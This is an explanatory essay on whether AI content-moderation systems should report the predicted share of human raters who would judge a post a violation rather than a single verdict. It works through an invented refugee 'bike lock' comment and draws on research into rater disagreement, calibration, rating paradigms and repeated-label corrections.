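# Should AI content judgments report expected human disagreement instead of a single verdict?

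## What a single verdict leaves out

An AI content judgment is a machine-learning system's decision about whether a text, such as a social-media post, a reader's comment or a chatbot's answer, is toxic, hateful, harmful or acceptable under a set of rules. Most systems give a verdict, a single label such as "violates" or "does not violate". But people often disagree about the same text, sometimes because their values differ. A system could instead report a split, the share of people expected to choose each label, such as 40% for "violates" and 60% for "does not violate".

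Platforms use AI content judgments to remove posts. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would transform its content enforcement over the next few years, and gave scams and illegal content as examples. By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), which cites Axios. Human moderators also use AI judgments to get through their queues. For almost a decade, many of them have relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive someone out of a discussion. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann,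 Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). It closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Developers also use the same tools to evaluate chatbots. Among 241 research papers that use or study Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues counted 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text for these models.

The person who wrote the post sees only the outcome. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes commenting software, warns the writer and rejects any comment whose Perspective score exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default. Meta employees complained in November 2026 that the company's AI misses nuance and takes down posts it should leave up. Meta replied that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content, and that people can appeal (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Content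 Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, 2026). Counting mistakes requires a correct answer for every post. When careful readers disagree, somebody has to choose that answer, usually by a vote.

### From several votes to one label

A model learns to judge content from examples labelled by raters, who may be crowd workers, professional moderators, or members of a group that the content targets. Several raters usually label each example, and the developer keeps the label that most of them chose. Suppose five raters read a comment. The comment enters the training data as "violates" whether all five choose that label or only three do, so the model has no way to learn that the two cases differed.

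The running example is an invented comment on a local news story about housing for refugees: "Wonderful news for the neighbourhood. I'm off to buy a second bike lock." Ten raters judge whether it violates the site's rule against demeaning people for where they come from. Four say it does and six say it does not. A majority vote labels the comment "does not violate", the same label it gives a remark about the weather that all ten raters passed.

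The label also depends on which raters happen to be chosen. If 40% of all potential raters would call the bike-lock comment a violation, and the developer picks three at random, the chance that at least two of them object is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. So about one time in three, the majority vote would label the comment a violation even though most potential raters would not.

| Share of people who would say "violates" | Chance that 3 raters return "violates" | Chance that 5 raters return "violates" |
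|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% |

With 101 raters, the chance that luck flips the label falls to about 2%, but the label still doesn't show the 40% who disagree with it.

Raters disagree on a large part of the data used to train content models. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social-media posts, three crowd workers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo found that the three disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports some disagreement on 85% of comments. These rates are hard to compare because extra raters and finer scales give people more chances to differ, and the 85% includes disagreement over whether a comment would be acceptable on any platform at all.

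What people disagree about is more informative than how often they disagree. For 42.6% of the 950 contested posts in HateXplain's test set, raters were split only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive", and none labelled it normal. They differed about where offence becomes hate, which is the line many removal policies have to draw.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a small language model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of the posts where raters had agreed and 58% of those where they had not. On a 2–1 vote, one of the three original raters picked at random would match the majority only two times in three, so the drop is less severe than it looks. More worrying, when the model misjudged a post on the line between hate and offensive, it still gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. Its training labels did not show which posts were close calls.

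### Four causes of an uncertain answer

Someone can learn that four of ten raters objected to the bike-lock comment, or that a model is unsure about it, without learning why. The uncertainty can have at least four causes, and they call for different responses.

Value disagreement is a split that remains even when raters understand the text and the question, have the same facts and answer carefully. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give the example "I hate boomers" in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* Everyone understands the sentence, but people disagree about whether a generation is the kind of group that hate speech can target, and rereading the sentence will not resolve that.

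Raters may disagree because they lack a fact or piece of context that would change or settle their answers. A post containing a slur may be an attack, or it may come from a member of the insulted group who uses the word with pride, and raters who cannot see the author have to guess. Automated systems often have even less information. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores a short text without knowing the speaker, the target or the conversation. It therefore gives the same words the same score everywhere.

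A rating error is a label that the rater would withdraw after a second, careful look. For example, a rater working quickly through hundreds of comments might miss the "not" in "I do not hate immigrants" and click "violates". In their survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that raters answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Not all of that inconsistency is error, because a person's answers also shift with their state of mind, as Basile, Fell and colleagues note in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021).

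HateXplain allows a partial check on how much of its disagreement comes from carelessness, because raters also highlighted the words that led them to their label. Muhumuza and colleagues compared pairs of raters in which one chose "hate" and the other "offensive". In 73.1% of these pairs, the words highlighted by both raters made up at least 30% of all the words either had highlighted, and some pairs highlighted identical words. People who highlight the same phrase but label it differently have probably both read it, though their values may differ or one of them may have understood the phrase differently. With three raters, a single mistake is also enough to turn 3–0 into 2–1.

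The fourth cause is model uncertainty, which comes from the system and may have nothing to do with the raters. For example, a forum's regulars might all recognise a newly coined insult and agree that it breaks the rules, while the model is uncertain because the word was not in its training data.

Systems can partly separate a model's ignorance from human disagreement. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) attempts this for software that reads emotions from faces, with one measure for faces that people find ambiguous and another for images unlike the training data. The ambiguity measure had a correlation of 0.657 with actual human disagreement (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). The unfamiliarity measure had a correlation of 0.586, so the two measures overlap considerably. The paper concludes that a single number can find contested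 faces but cannot separate them from unfamiliar ones. For emotion labels on text, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) reports correlations of 0.489 and 0.556 during development, under two training methods, which fell to 0.336 and 0.417 on new test data. Those figures compare averages for 23 emotion categories, so they are weak evidence that a system could identify why its judgment of a particular comment is uncertain.

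Disagreement over a single comment can also have several causes. Khurana and colleagues' example "Wow, they are such a great community" lacks the context that would show whether the writer is being sarcastic, and even readers who agree that it is sarcasm may differ over how serious the insult is. The "4 of 10" reported for the bike-lock comment can likewise combine different reasons for objecting. One of the four raters who objected may have misclicked, and another may know the writer's history of baiting refugees. The other two may think it demeaning to hint, however lightly, that refugees are thieves, while the six who passed the comment see a tasteless joke that the rules permit.

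### Two meanings of 0.4

If a model gives the bike-lock comment a score of 0.4 for "violates", the score can mean that 40% of people would object. It can also mean that the model is 40% sure the comment is a violation, assuming there is a correct answer that the model hasn't been able to determine.

Researchers have read Perspective's scores both as the share of people who would find a comment toxic and as a single verdict. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains that a score of 0.7 means 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a widely used test of whether language models produce toxic text, treats the score as a "probability of toxicity" and labels everything above 0.5 toxic.

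Hartmann and colleagues reject both readings, saying that the score doesn't correspond to the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or the agreement among raters. Part of the problem is that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. This matters even if every comment is simply toxic or not. On the balanced dataset, a score of 0.4 means the odds that a comment is toxic are 2 to 3. On a site where one comment in ten is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for this comment become 2 to 27, a probability of about 7%.

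A model could be right under either meaning, but asking more people would show the difference. Suppose the model understands the bike-lock comment well and predicts that 40% of readers will object. If a hundred readers were asked, about forty would object. Now suppose another comment depends on a slang word the model has never seen. The model gives a 40% chance that the word is a slur to which everyone objects, and a 60% chance that it is harmless and nobody does. The expected share of objections is again 40%, but either all hundred readers would object or none would.

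More training data, or a note explaining the slang, would move the slang comment's score to 0 or 1. The same help would leave the bike-lock comment's score near 0.4, to the extent that raters split over values, because 0.4 is already the correct answer. Giving raters more context could change the split if some of them were missing a fact, but adding more raters would only measure it more precisely.

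Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its own top answer. A model that gives "violates" a probability of 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6, because its top answer is "does not violate". Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Machine-learning researchers usually check it against verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) describes a model as well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, where "right" means matching the majority label. Answers given with 60% confidence should then match that label 60% of the time. For contested content, it is more useful to check the model's probabilities against individual raters' labels. Across the comments to which a model gives "violates" a probability of 0.4, about 40% of raters' labels should be "violates".

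The majority label for the bike-lock comment is "does not violate", so a model that predicts majority labels perfectly will give that answer with 100% confidence. The model is then perfectly calibrated to the verdicts, but it fails the check against human disagreement because its output gives the moderator no sign that anyone would object.

### From noise to information

For decades researchers treated disagreement among raters as noise around a true label. An influential 1979 method by the statisticians Dawid and Skene estimates each rater's error rate and uses it to infer the item's true label. *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, called the idea of one correct interpretation a myth and argued that disagreement is "not noise but signal". Their evidence came mostly from medical sentences. Raters all agreed that "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications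 of typhus" expresses a treatment, but they disagreed about a sentence on using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Their disagreement reflected the sentence's ambiguity about what antibiotics do. Aroyo and Welty still marked as low quality any worker who consistently disagreed with the crowd and seldom agreed with anyone else.

Basile and colleagues extended the argument from collecting labels to testing models. Other researchers had proposed cleaning up test sets or testing only on items where raters agree, and Basile and colleagues answered that this discards information and hides what the task is really like. They also observed that individual differences are fairly small on matters of fact but "snowball" when opinions and values are involved. A year later, Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation",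 which much of the field now uses. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all be valid, and excluded errors such as attention slips from the term. Plank gave "Is this comment toxic?" as one example of a question for which it often makes no sense to assume a single true answer.

By 2026 the field was moving towards predicting the whole distribution of labels, according to Xu and Jurgens's survey of more than 110 works. The causes of disagreement have received less attention. Khurana and colleagues examined the experiments in 64 papers and say that the difference between a text that lacks context and a text that divides people's values is one of the matters still understudied.

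## When to give a verdict and when to report a split

A system that judges the bike-lock comment can return at least four kinds of answer.

| Output | What a moderator might read about the bike-lock comment |
|---|---|
| Verdict under a written rule | "Does not violate the rule against demeaning people for where they come from." |
| Predicted split | "About 40% of this site's readers would say it violates the rule." |
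| Verdict with a split | "Does not violate the rule. About 40% of readers would disagree." |
| Range of reasonable views | "Some readers would see a hint that refugees steal. Others would see a tasteless joke that the rule allows." |

The second and fourth outputs correspond to two kinds of pluralism defined in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A model has Overton pluralism if it presents every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. The paper also describes steerable models, which answer from a perspective that the user picks. A steerable model would still give a single verdict, such as the one a refugee charity would reach.

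Taken literally, the distributional definition would be a bad way to moderate. If 40% of readers think a comment violates the rules, a model that answers "violates" on 40% of its runs and "does not violate" on the rest matches them perfectly, but what happens to each commenter depends on chance. The system has to report the share of readers expected to give each answer.

Shares can also hide how strongly people disagree. Most rating forms make people pick one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare this with a form on which raters mark every label they find reasonable. Suppose two of the ten bike-lock raters accept only "violates", three accept only "does not violate", and five accept either. If two of those five pick "violates" when they have to choose, the result is 4 of 10. The result would be the same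 if four raters accepted only "violates" and six accepted only "does not violate". But either decision would be much easier to defend with the first group, in which eight of ten raters find it reasonable to leave the comment up and seven find it reasonable to remove it.

### Applying a rule or giving one's own view

Whether raters split also depends on the question they answer. In prescriptive rating, they apply a written rule whether or not they like it. In descriptive rating, they give their own view. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and compared them in an experiment. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group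 answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

| Group | Average agreement between raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement. The formula is (A − C) / (1 − C), where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected if raters assigned labels at random in the same proportions. The descriptive group's figures imply that C was about 67%, so its observed agreement of 73.9% is only slightly better than chance.

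Only the detailed guidelines increased agreement. Raters with a short definition agreed no more than raters who gave their personal feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. The ten bike-lock raters had only a one-line rule, so their split probably reflects their own views at least as much as the site's.

A longer rule could get raters to agree almost unanimously in either direction. If the site added "hinting that a group commits crimes counts as demeaning", careful raters would mostly vote to remove the comment. If it added "jokes that make no direct claim about a group are allowed", they would mostly vote to keep it. High agreement therefore shows that raters can follow the rule, but the rule may still be a poor one. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a cautionary tale about researchers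 who classified television programmes by violence and focused on getting raters to agree. They ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A site that wants to know how people would judge a comment under its rule has to ask them that question. Asking only whether the comment has certain features, and letting software apply the rule, can overstate how many violations people would find. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using four invented codes, including a policy for forum comments. For each code, 20 people per condition labelled each of 2,000 items. One group said whether any of three features was present, and the other read the rule and said whether the item broke it. People found fewer violations when they judged the rule, even though the rule depended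 only on those features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and 15 to 20 points for school meals and pets. Only 3.5% of individual comments showed a statistically significant difference, but with 20 raters on each side the test could detect only large differences. Models trained on the feature labels also overpredicted violations.

Even a verdict under a written rule may hide disagreement over what the rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 rules from the "constitution" that guides Anthropic's Claude models and had five other language models judge whether conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. Counting a single dissenter makes disagreement easy to find, and some of the rules are very vague ("indicate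 a desire solely for humanity's benefit"). Rewriting the rules or telling the models how to interpret them made the judgments more consistent.

A model may also fail to apply the rule it has. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that models often gave a text the same label under two criteria that called for different ones. A verdict that appears to follow the site's rule may therefore reflect a general standard for unsafe content instead. People cannot always settle which verdict is right, either. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026), models applied the social network Bluesky's policy and tended to cite different parts of it when they disagreed. When human judges chose the better decision in such cases, their agreement with one another was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa (the version for two judges)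 of 0.27.

### The case for reporting a split

Reporting a split keeps dissent visible, whereas a majority vote on the bike-lock comment removes the four objectors from the record. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) points out that dissenters may know more than the majority. A rater from the community that a comment targets may recognise an insult that the others miss. That rater's label is statistically "biased" because it is far from the average, but the average may be what reflects prejudice.

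Reporting a split also lets whoever is responsible for the decision set the threshold. Guerdan and colleagues treat a comment as toxic if the share of people who would call it toxic is at least τ. They describe τ as a policy choice, and note that the makers of Civil Comments, a dataset for training toxicity classifiers, set it at 0.5. The bike-lock comment counts as toxic at 0.3 but not at 0.5. A support forum for newly arrived refugees might choose 0.3, while a forum for political argument might choose 0.6. If both buy a model that returns only majority verdicts, both must use 0.5 unless they get new labels. Weighing the harm of wrongly removing a comment against the harm of wrongly keeping one can help a site choose τ.

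The last argument for reporting a split is that it is more honest. "This comment is demeaning" has the same form as "this comment contains a phone number", although only the second is a plain fact. "About 40% of our readers would call it demeaning" is a factual claim that a survey can test. Perspective's documentation made this kind of claim about Perspective's scores, according to a user who quotes it on GitHub. Hartmann and colleagues found that the scores do not correspond to agreement among raters, so such claims need to be checked with a survey.

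### Objections

The people who write a rule decide what it means. If the site's rule covers hints of criminality, the bike-lock comment violates it even if 60% of readers would let it through. OpenAI built its moderation system on this view. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that when instructions are imprecise, raters rely on their own judgment and label inconsistently, which makes the rules harder for the model to learn. They therefore held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and make the instructions more precise.

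This objection succeeds wherever the rule contains an answer. But Röttger and colleagues, who recommend prescriptive rating for platforms that enforce a policy, concede that no guidelines can cover every post. Where there is a gap, a single label hides it, while a split among trained raters shows the rule's author which clause to rewrite. Courts have the same difficulty. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, counted 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided in the 20 years to June 2024, of which 26 had dissents and seven ended 5–4. Easy disputes seldom reach the Supreme Court, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary cases. The Court is still a useful model for the third output in the table, because it issues one binding decision and publishes the dissent with it.

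More troublingly, an accurate split may record prejudice. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely than Black raters to call African American English toxic. A model that predicts those raters well will reproduce their bias. Sorensen and colleagues likewise warn that a model matched to a population repeats common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. Going back to verdicts would not help, since a majority vote of the same raters contains the same prejudice and hides it. A site can instead compare the splits of different groups and limit which decisions can rest on a split. For example, it could forbid moderators to remove a post because of its dialect, however many readers object. Fleisig and colleagues want developers to state such limits openly, because people cannot easily contest unwritten limits.

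Splits can also mislead people about facts. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite clear evidence or consensus for one of them. Suppose a commenter claims that the council gives every refugee a free car, and 30% of readers believe it. Their belief has no bearing on whether the claim is true, and reporting the 30% beside a correction would make the claim look more credible. The system should use evidence to judge whether the claim is false, and report a split only on whether the site should remove false claims of this kind. Kraus and Kroll make a similar distinction between tasks. When raters disagree about how often a name appears in a document, at least one has miscounted, but disagreement about whether a remark is sexist reflects different experiences and beliefs and is worth keeping.

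On questions of value, reporting the share of people who hold each view can reduce false balance. Listing the views without shares makes a 95–5 split sound like 50–50. Sorensen and colleagues suggest adding the level of support for each view, though they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people who disliked AI answers to political questions commonly complained about false balance, but also about debatable conclusions presented as definite truths.

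Someone must still decide whether a comment stays up, and a moderator with a long queue may feel that a reported split such as "40%" just leaves the decision to them. Fleisig and colleagues accept that a single output is sometimes unavoidable. A site can produce that output automatically by applying a threshold to the split, and keep the split on record for appeals and for revising the rules.

The extra work for people depends on how many cases are contested. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities and found that 13.5% belonged to disputed cases, in which at least two moderators had taken opposing actions. Almost half of the disputed cases involved a bot, and human moderators often restored what bots had removed, which looks more like correcting errors than a conflict of values. However, a case that only one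 moderator looked at could not count as disputed. The communities were also mostly political or controversial and had chosen to publish their logs, so the 13.5% figure is a rough guide for other sites.

Finally, a platform could use a split to dodge responsibility. It could tell a user, "We removed your post because 62% of users would find it offensive," without citing a rule or acknowledging that anyone made a choice. But people at the platform chose the threshold and whose opinions to count. If the notice states the rule, the threshold and the reason for the decision, users can challenge those choices. A platform can dodge responsibility at least as easily with a single verdict, by blaming the AI for finding a violation.

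### Accuracy and legitimacy

Huang argues that accuracy should not be the main test for hard cases, because measuring it requires a correct answer to compare with. Facebook, for instance, has checked its moderators' decisions against a panel of three reviewers, but reviewers can disagree too. Huang would judge moderation by its legitimacy, meaning whether the platform can justify its power over people's speech in a way those people could accept. Platforms need this justification because they have no electoral mandate or constitution behind them.

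Huang argues that decisions in easy cases should be accurate, fast and transparent. In hard cases, the platform owes people good reasons and a say in the process, including the chance to appeal. The European Union's Digital Services Act already gives users the right to an explanation and an appeal.

Huang lists four things that can make a case hard: complicated facts or context, a vague rule, conflicting rules, and a rule whose wording contradicts its purpose or some higher principle. Facebook faced conflicting rules when it removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War under its ban on child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance. A rule conflicted with higher principles when Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, found that the removal followed Facebook's rules but overturned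 it because it went against the company's stated values and international human rights law.

Huang makes a good case against using one accuracy score for everything. But the proposal needs a way to tell hard cases from easy ones, which Huang admits is difficult. A platform could also excuse an embarrassing mistake by calling the case hard. Even in hard cases, moderators can get facts wrong, such as who said what to whom, so accuracy still matters there.

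A predicted split can help sort easy cases from hard ones. If a model reliably predicts that 98% of trained raters would agree, the case is probably easy. But a split does not supply the reasons Huang asks for. The person who wrote the bike-lock comment deserves an explanation of why hinting at theft does or doesn't demean refugees, and telling them that 40% would object does not explain this.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) adopts Huang's division of labour, in which models handle easy cases and give reasons to human experts in hard ones. Those reasons need checking. In *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), AI agents with different priorities judged a comment whose writer accused "these people" of losing their grip on reality and "destroying everything we built". Agents that focused on harm and community norms decided to remove it, while those that focused on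 free expression and the law decided to keep it. Human raters also disagreed strongly. The paper cautions that the agents may have made up their justifications after reaching a decision. Its method also could not show whether the agents disagreed over values or because it was unclear who "these people" were.

### Three test cases

Suppose a user writes "I will kill you" to another user. This sentence counts as violence under OpenAI's categories, although Markov and colleagues note that it may be acceptable in fiction. Nine of ten raters say it breaks the rules, and the tenth passes it. The tenth may have misread it or assumed that the users were friends joking. Once a moderator has checked the conversation and ruled out a joke or a story, the system should give a verdict. Telling the sender that "90% of people consider this a threat" would make threats seem like a matter of taste. The verdict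 should stay the same even if 40% of a rough forum's members tolerated threats, because the rule is clear and protects people who might be outvoted.

Khurana and colleagues class a reclaimed slur as a text that lacks context, since the reader needs to know who wrote it. Suppose 10% of raters would object if they knew the writer belonged to the group, and 90% would object if they knew the writer did not. If the raters can't tell, and half assume the writer belongs while half assume the opposite, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50% will object. That figure describes neither situation, and a site that treated it as a conflict of values would be wrong in both. The system should say what context is missing and report the two splits separately. If the site can't find out who the writer is, or shouldn't ask, it needs a rule about who gets the benefit of the doubt. It also matters whose judgments the site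 consults, because members of the group may read the word differently from outsiders.

Suppose someone posts this religious satire: "Thank you for calling Heaven. All our deities are busy. Your prayer is important to us." Readers understand the joke, and no further fact would settle whether it shows contempt for believers or only makes fun of a belief. Kraus and Kroll expect judgments about religious speech to vary with where raters live and who they are. If the site's rule bans attacks on people for their religion but allows mockery of beliefs, the verdict is "does not violate", and a split would show how many readers dislike the rule. If the rule bans only "disrespect towards religion", its wording doesn't settle the matter, so the system should report the split for a named group of readers, and a moderator should decide and give reasons. A chatbot asked about the joke doesn't have to decide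 whether to remove it, so it can explain the range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to write such answers.

### Choosing the output

A site can work through these steps for each type of content, using a sample of comments:

1. Separate out any question of fact and answer it from evidence.
2. Look for missing context that would change people's answers. If nobody can supply it, report a separate answer for each possibility.
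3. Ask trained raters to apply the full written rule. If nearly all of them agree, give a verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues treated an item as highly contentious when at least 20% of its labels disagreed, which is a reasonable starting point, though they chose the figure as a rule of thumb.
4. If the raters still divide, report the split and say whose it is. If the site has to act, add a verdict based on a threshold it has published, with a reason that a named person or team will defend.
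5. If nobody has reliable figures for the shares, describe the range of reasonable views and say that the shares are unknown.

The bike-lock comment reaches step 4. Its literal meaning is clear, but the rule does not specify whether a hint counts as demeaning. With a threshold of 50%, the site would leave the comment up, record that about 40% of raters objected, and ask whoever writes the rules to decide whether hints count.

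## Telling value disagreement from mistakes and missing information

A site that reports a split as a difference in values will mislead people if some of its raters misclicked or lacked a fact. To find out whether any did, it has to go back to the raters. It can repeat the question, give them more context, and ask for their reasons.

Which of these helps depends on what went wrong. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble, and the table gives a way to check for each.

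| Source | What it means | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | Ask the same rater again |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Clarify the question |
| Impossibility | The item itself contains too little information | Add context |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | Ask for reasons, after the checks above |
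| Identity | The wrong people did the rating, or an AI did it | Check who the raters were |

"Impossibility" means missing information, and "subjectivity" includes value disagreement. Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions for subjectivity, as they do for ambiguity. That suits a team that needs one label per item, but it would remove the disagreement that a site may want to report.

Mistaking the cause of disagreement can also hurt the raters. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay for them, although so much disagreement more likely meant that the task was unclear.

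### Asking the same rater again

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use repeated answers to separate stable opinions from noise. They want to recover each rater's "primary label", the label the rater would choose most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. A "flip" is any answer that differs from it. For a question with two possible labels, the method has four steps.

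1. **Measure self-contradiction.** Find *r*, how often raters change their answer when they see an item twice. Jigsaw's collection of 1.8 million comments includes 100,696 repeated labels, too few to do this for each comment, so the method pools comments with similar splits. Where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", *r* was 0.291.
2. **Convert it to a flip rate.** Raters contradict themselves when exactly one of their two answers is a flip. If *p* is the chance of a flip, *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2. With *r* = 0.291, *p* is about 0.176.
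3. **Correct the split.** If *q* is the observed share of "violates" labels, the share of raters whose primary label is "violates" is (*q* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). If the same flip rate applies to the bike-lock comment, this is (0.4 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 35%.
4. **Test the classifier again.** Draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares, and score the classifier against those instead of the majority label.

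The bike-lock split therefore moves from 40–60 to about 35–65. Flips pull every split towards 50–50, so the correction moves it back towards the majority. This can go too far, because if the minority is smaller than the flip rate, the formula gives a negative share, which the method sets to zero. One dissenter in ten would disappear from the result wherever the flip rate is 10% or more, even if that person would never change their mind.

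Most of the disagreement in Jigsaw's data remained after the correction. Gordon and colleagues measured performance as the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one, so guessing would score 0.5. One popular model scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against the corrected labels. A hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority would score only 0.734 against the corrected labels.

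To check the method, they used 577 comments that some raters had each labelled at least three times, and took each rater's most frequent answer as that rater's primary label. The correction closed 27.4% of the gap between measured accuracy and accuracy on those primary labels, so most of the gap remained.

For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's answers from those of similar raters and count wrong predictions as flips. This is riskier than using repeated labels, because a rater with a firm but unusual view looks the same as a careless one.

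*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that raters contradict their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. In the study, 16 crowd workers labeled 50 contested items in each of four language tasks, then repeated the work two weeks later. On offensive language, workers agreed with one another 68.3% of the time and with their own earlier answers 74.4% of the time, so asking a different person changed the answer only slightly more often than asking the same person again.

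Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two kinds of agreement would reveal why raters split on an item. If raters disagree with one another but stick to their own answers, the item should be subjective. If they also contradict themselves, it should be ambiguous or difficult. By this test, 18% of the offensive-language items were subjective and 30% ambiguous. But when two experts judged the causes by reading the items, their judgments had no significant relationship with the test's results. The experts also barely agreed with each other on the offensive-language items (a kappa of 0.26), so their judgments were a poor standard for checking the test. The evidence is too weak to justify using the test to sort individual comments, though it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

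Consistency is a weak sign of a value judgment because people can make the same mistake every time. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two raters who see the comment "Whatever you say, boss" twice. They agree that sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly misses subtle sarcasm and labels the comment "not offensive" both times. Conversely, a rater who changes their answer may be torn. Gordon and colleagues say a fact-checker who reverses a judgment has probably focused on a different part of the article the second time, and might accept either label.

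One study also provides some evidence against pooling items by how contested they are. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence followed from another, then reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later. How often they rejected their own work varied greatly between raters but hardly at all between items. Four raters on a different task are too few to be conclusive, but a site that repeats questions should estimate flip rates for each rater as well as for each type of comment.

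Few researchers check whether raters give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In an archive of more than 80,000 papers, Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 that reported this consistency. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees said of checking one's own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

### Adding context or clarifying the question

Giving raters a fact they lack should change or settle their answers, and clarifying the question should help when they understand it differently. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether each remedy works on the problem it is meant to fix.

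Raters in one study marked a range on a toxicity scale instead of a single point. A wide range means the rater finds many scores acceptable, so the average width measures ambiguity. Disagreement is the overlap expected by chance minus the actual overlap between the raters' ranges. On a scale from 0 to 1, suppose one rater marks 0.2 to 0.4 and another marks 0.6 to 0.8. Both are fairly sure, since each range is only 0.2 wide, but their ranges do not overlap. The overlap expected by chance is 20%, so the disagreement score is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2. If they instead mark 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.9, each range overlaps 83% of the other, compared with 60% expected by chance. The disagreement score falls to 0.6 − 0.83 = −0.23, while ambiguity triples to 0.6.

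The experiment used 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with about five raters per comment in each of three conditions. One group saw only the comment. A second group also saw the comment it replied to. A third group saw new guidelines, which other crowd workers had written after discussing their disagreements in small groups. Under one guideline, statements about policies rather than people are not toxic.

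Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% among the most ambiguous tenth of comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth. Each tenth contains only five comments, and extreme scores tend to fall when measured again. But that fall would happen with either remedy, and in each group only the matching remedy produced a statistically significant reduction. This is modest evidence that ambiguity and disagreement are different problems.

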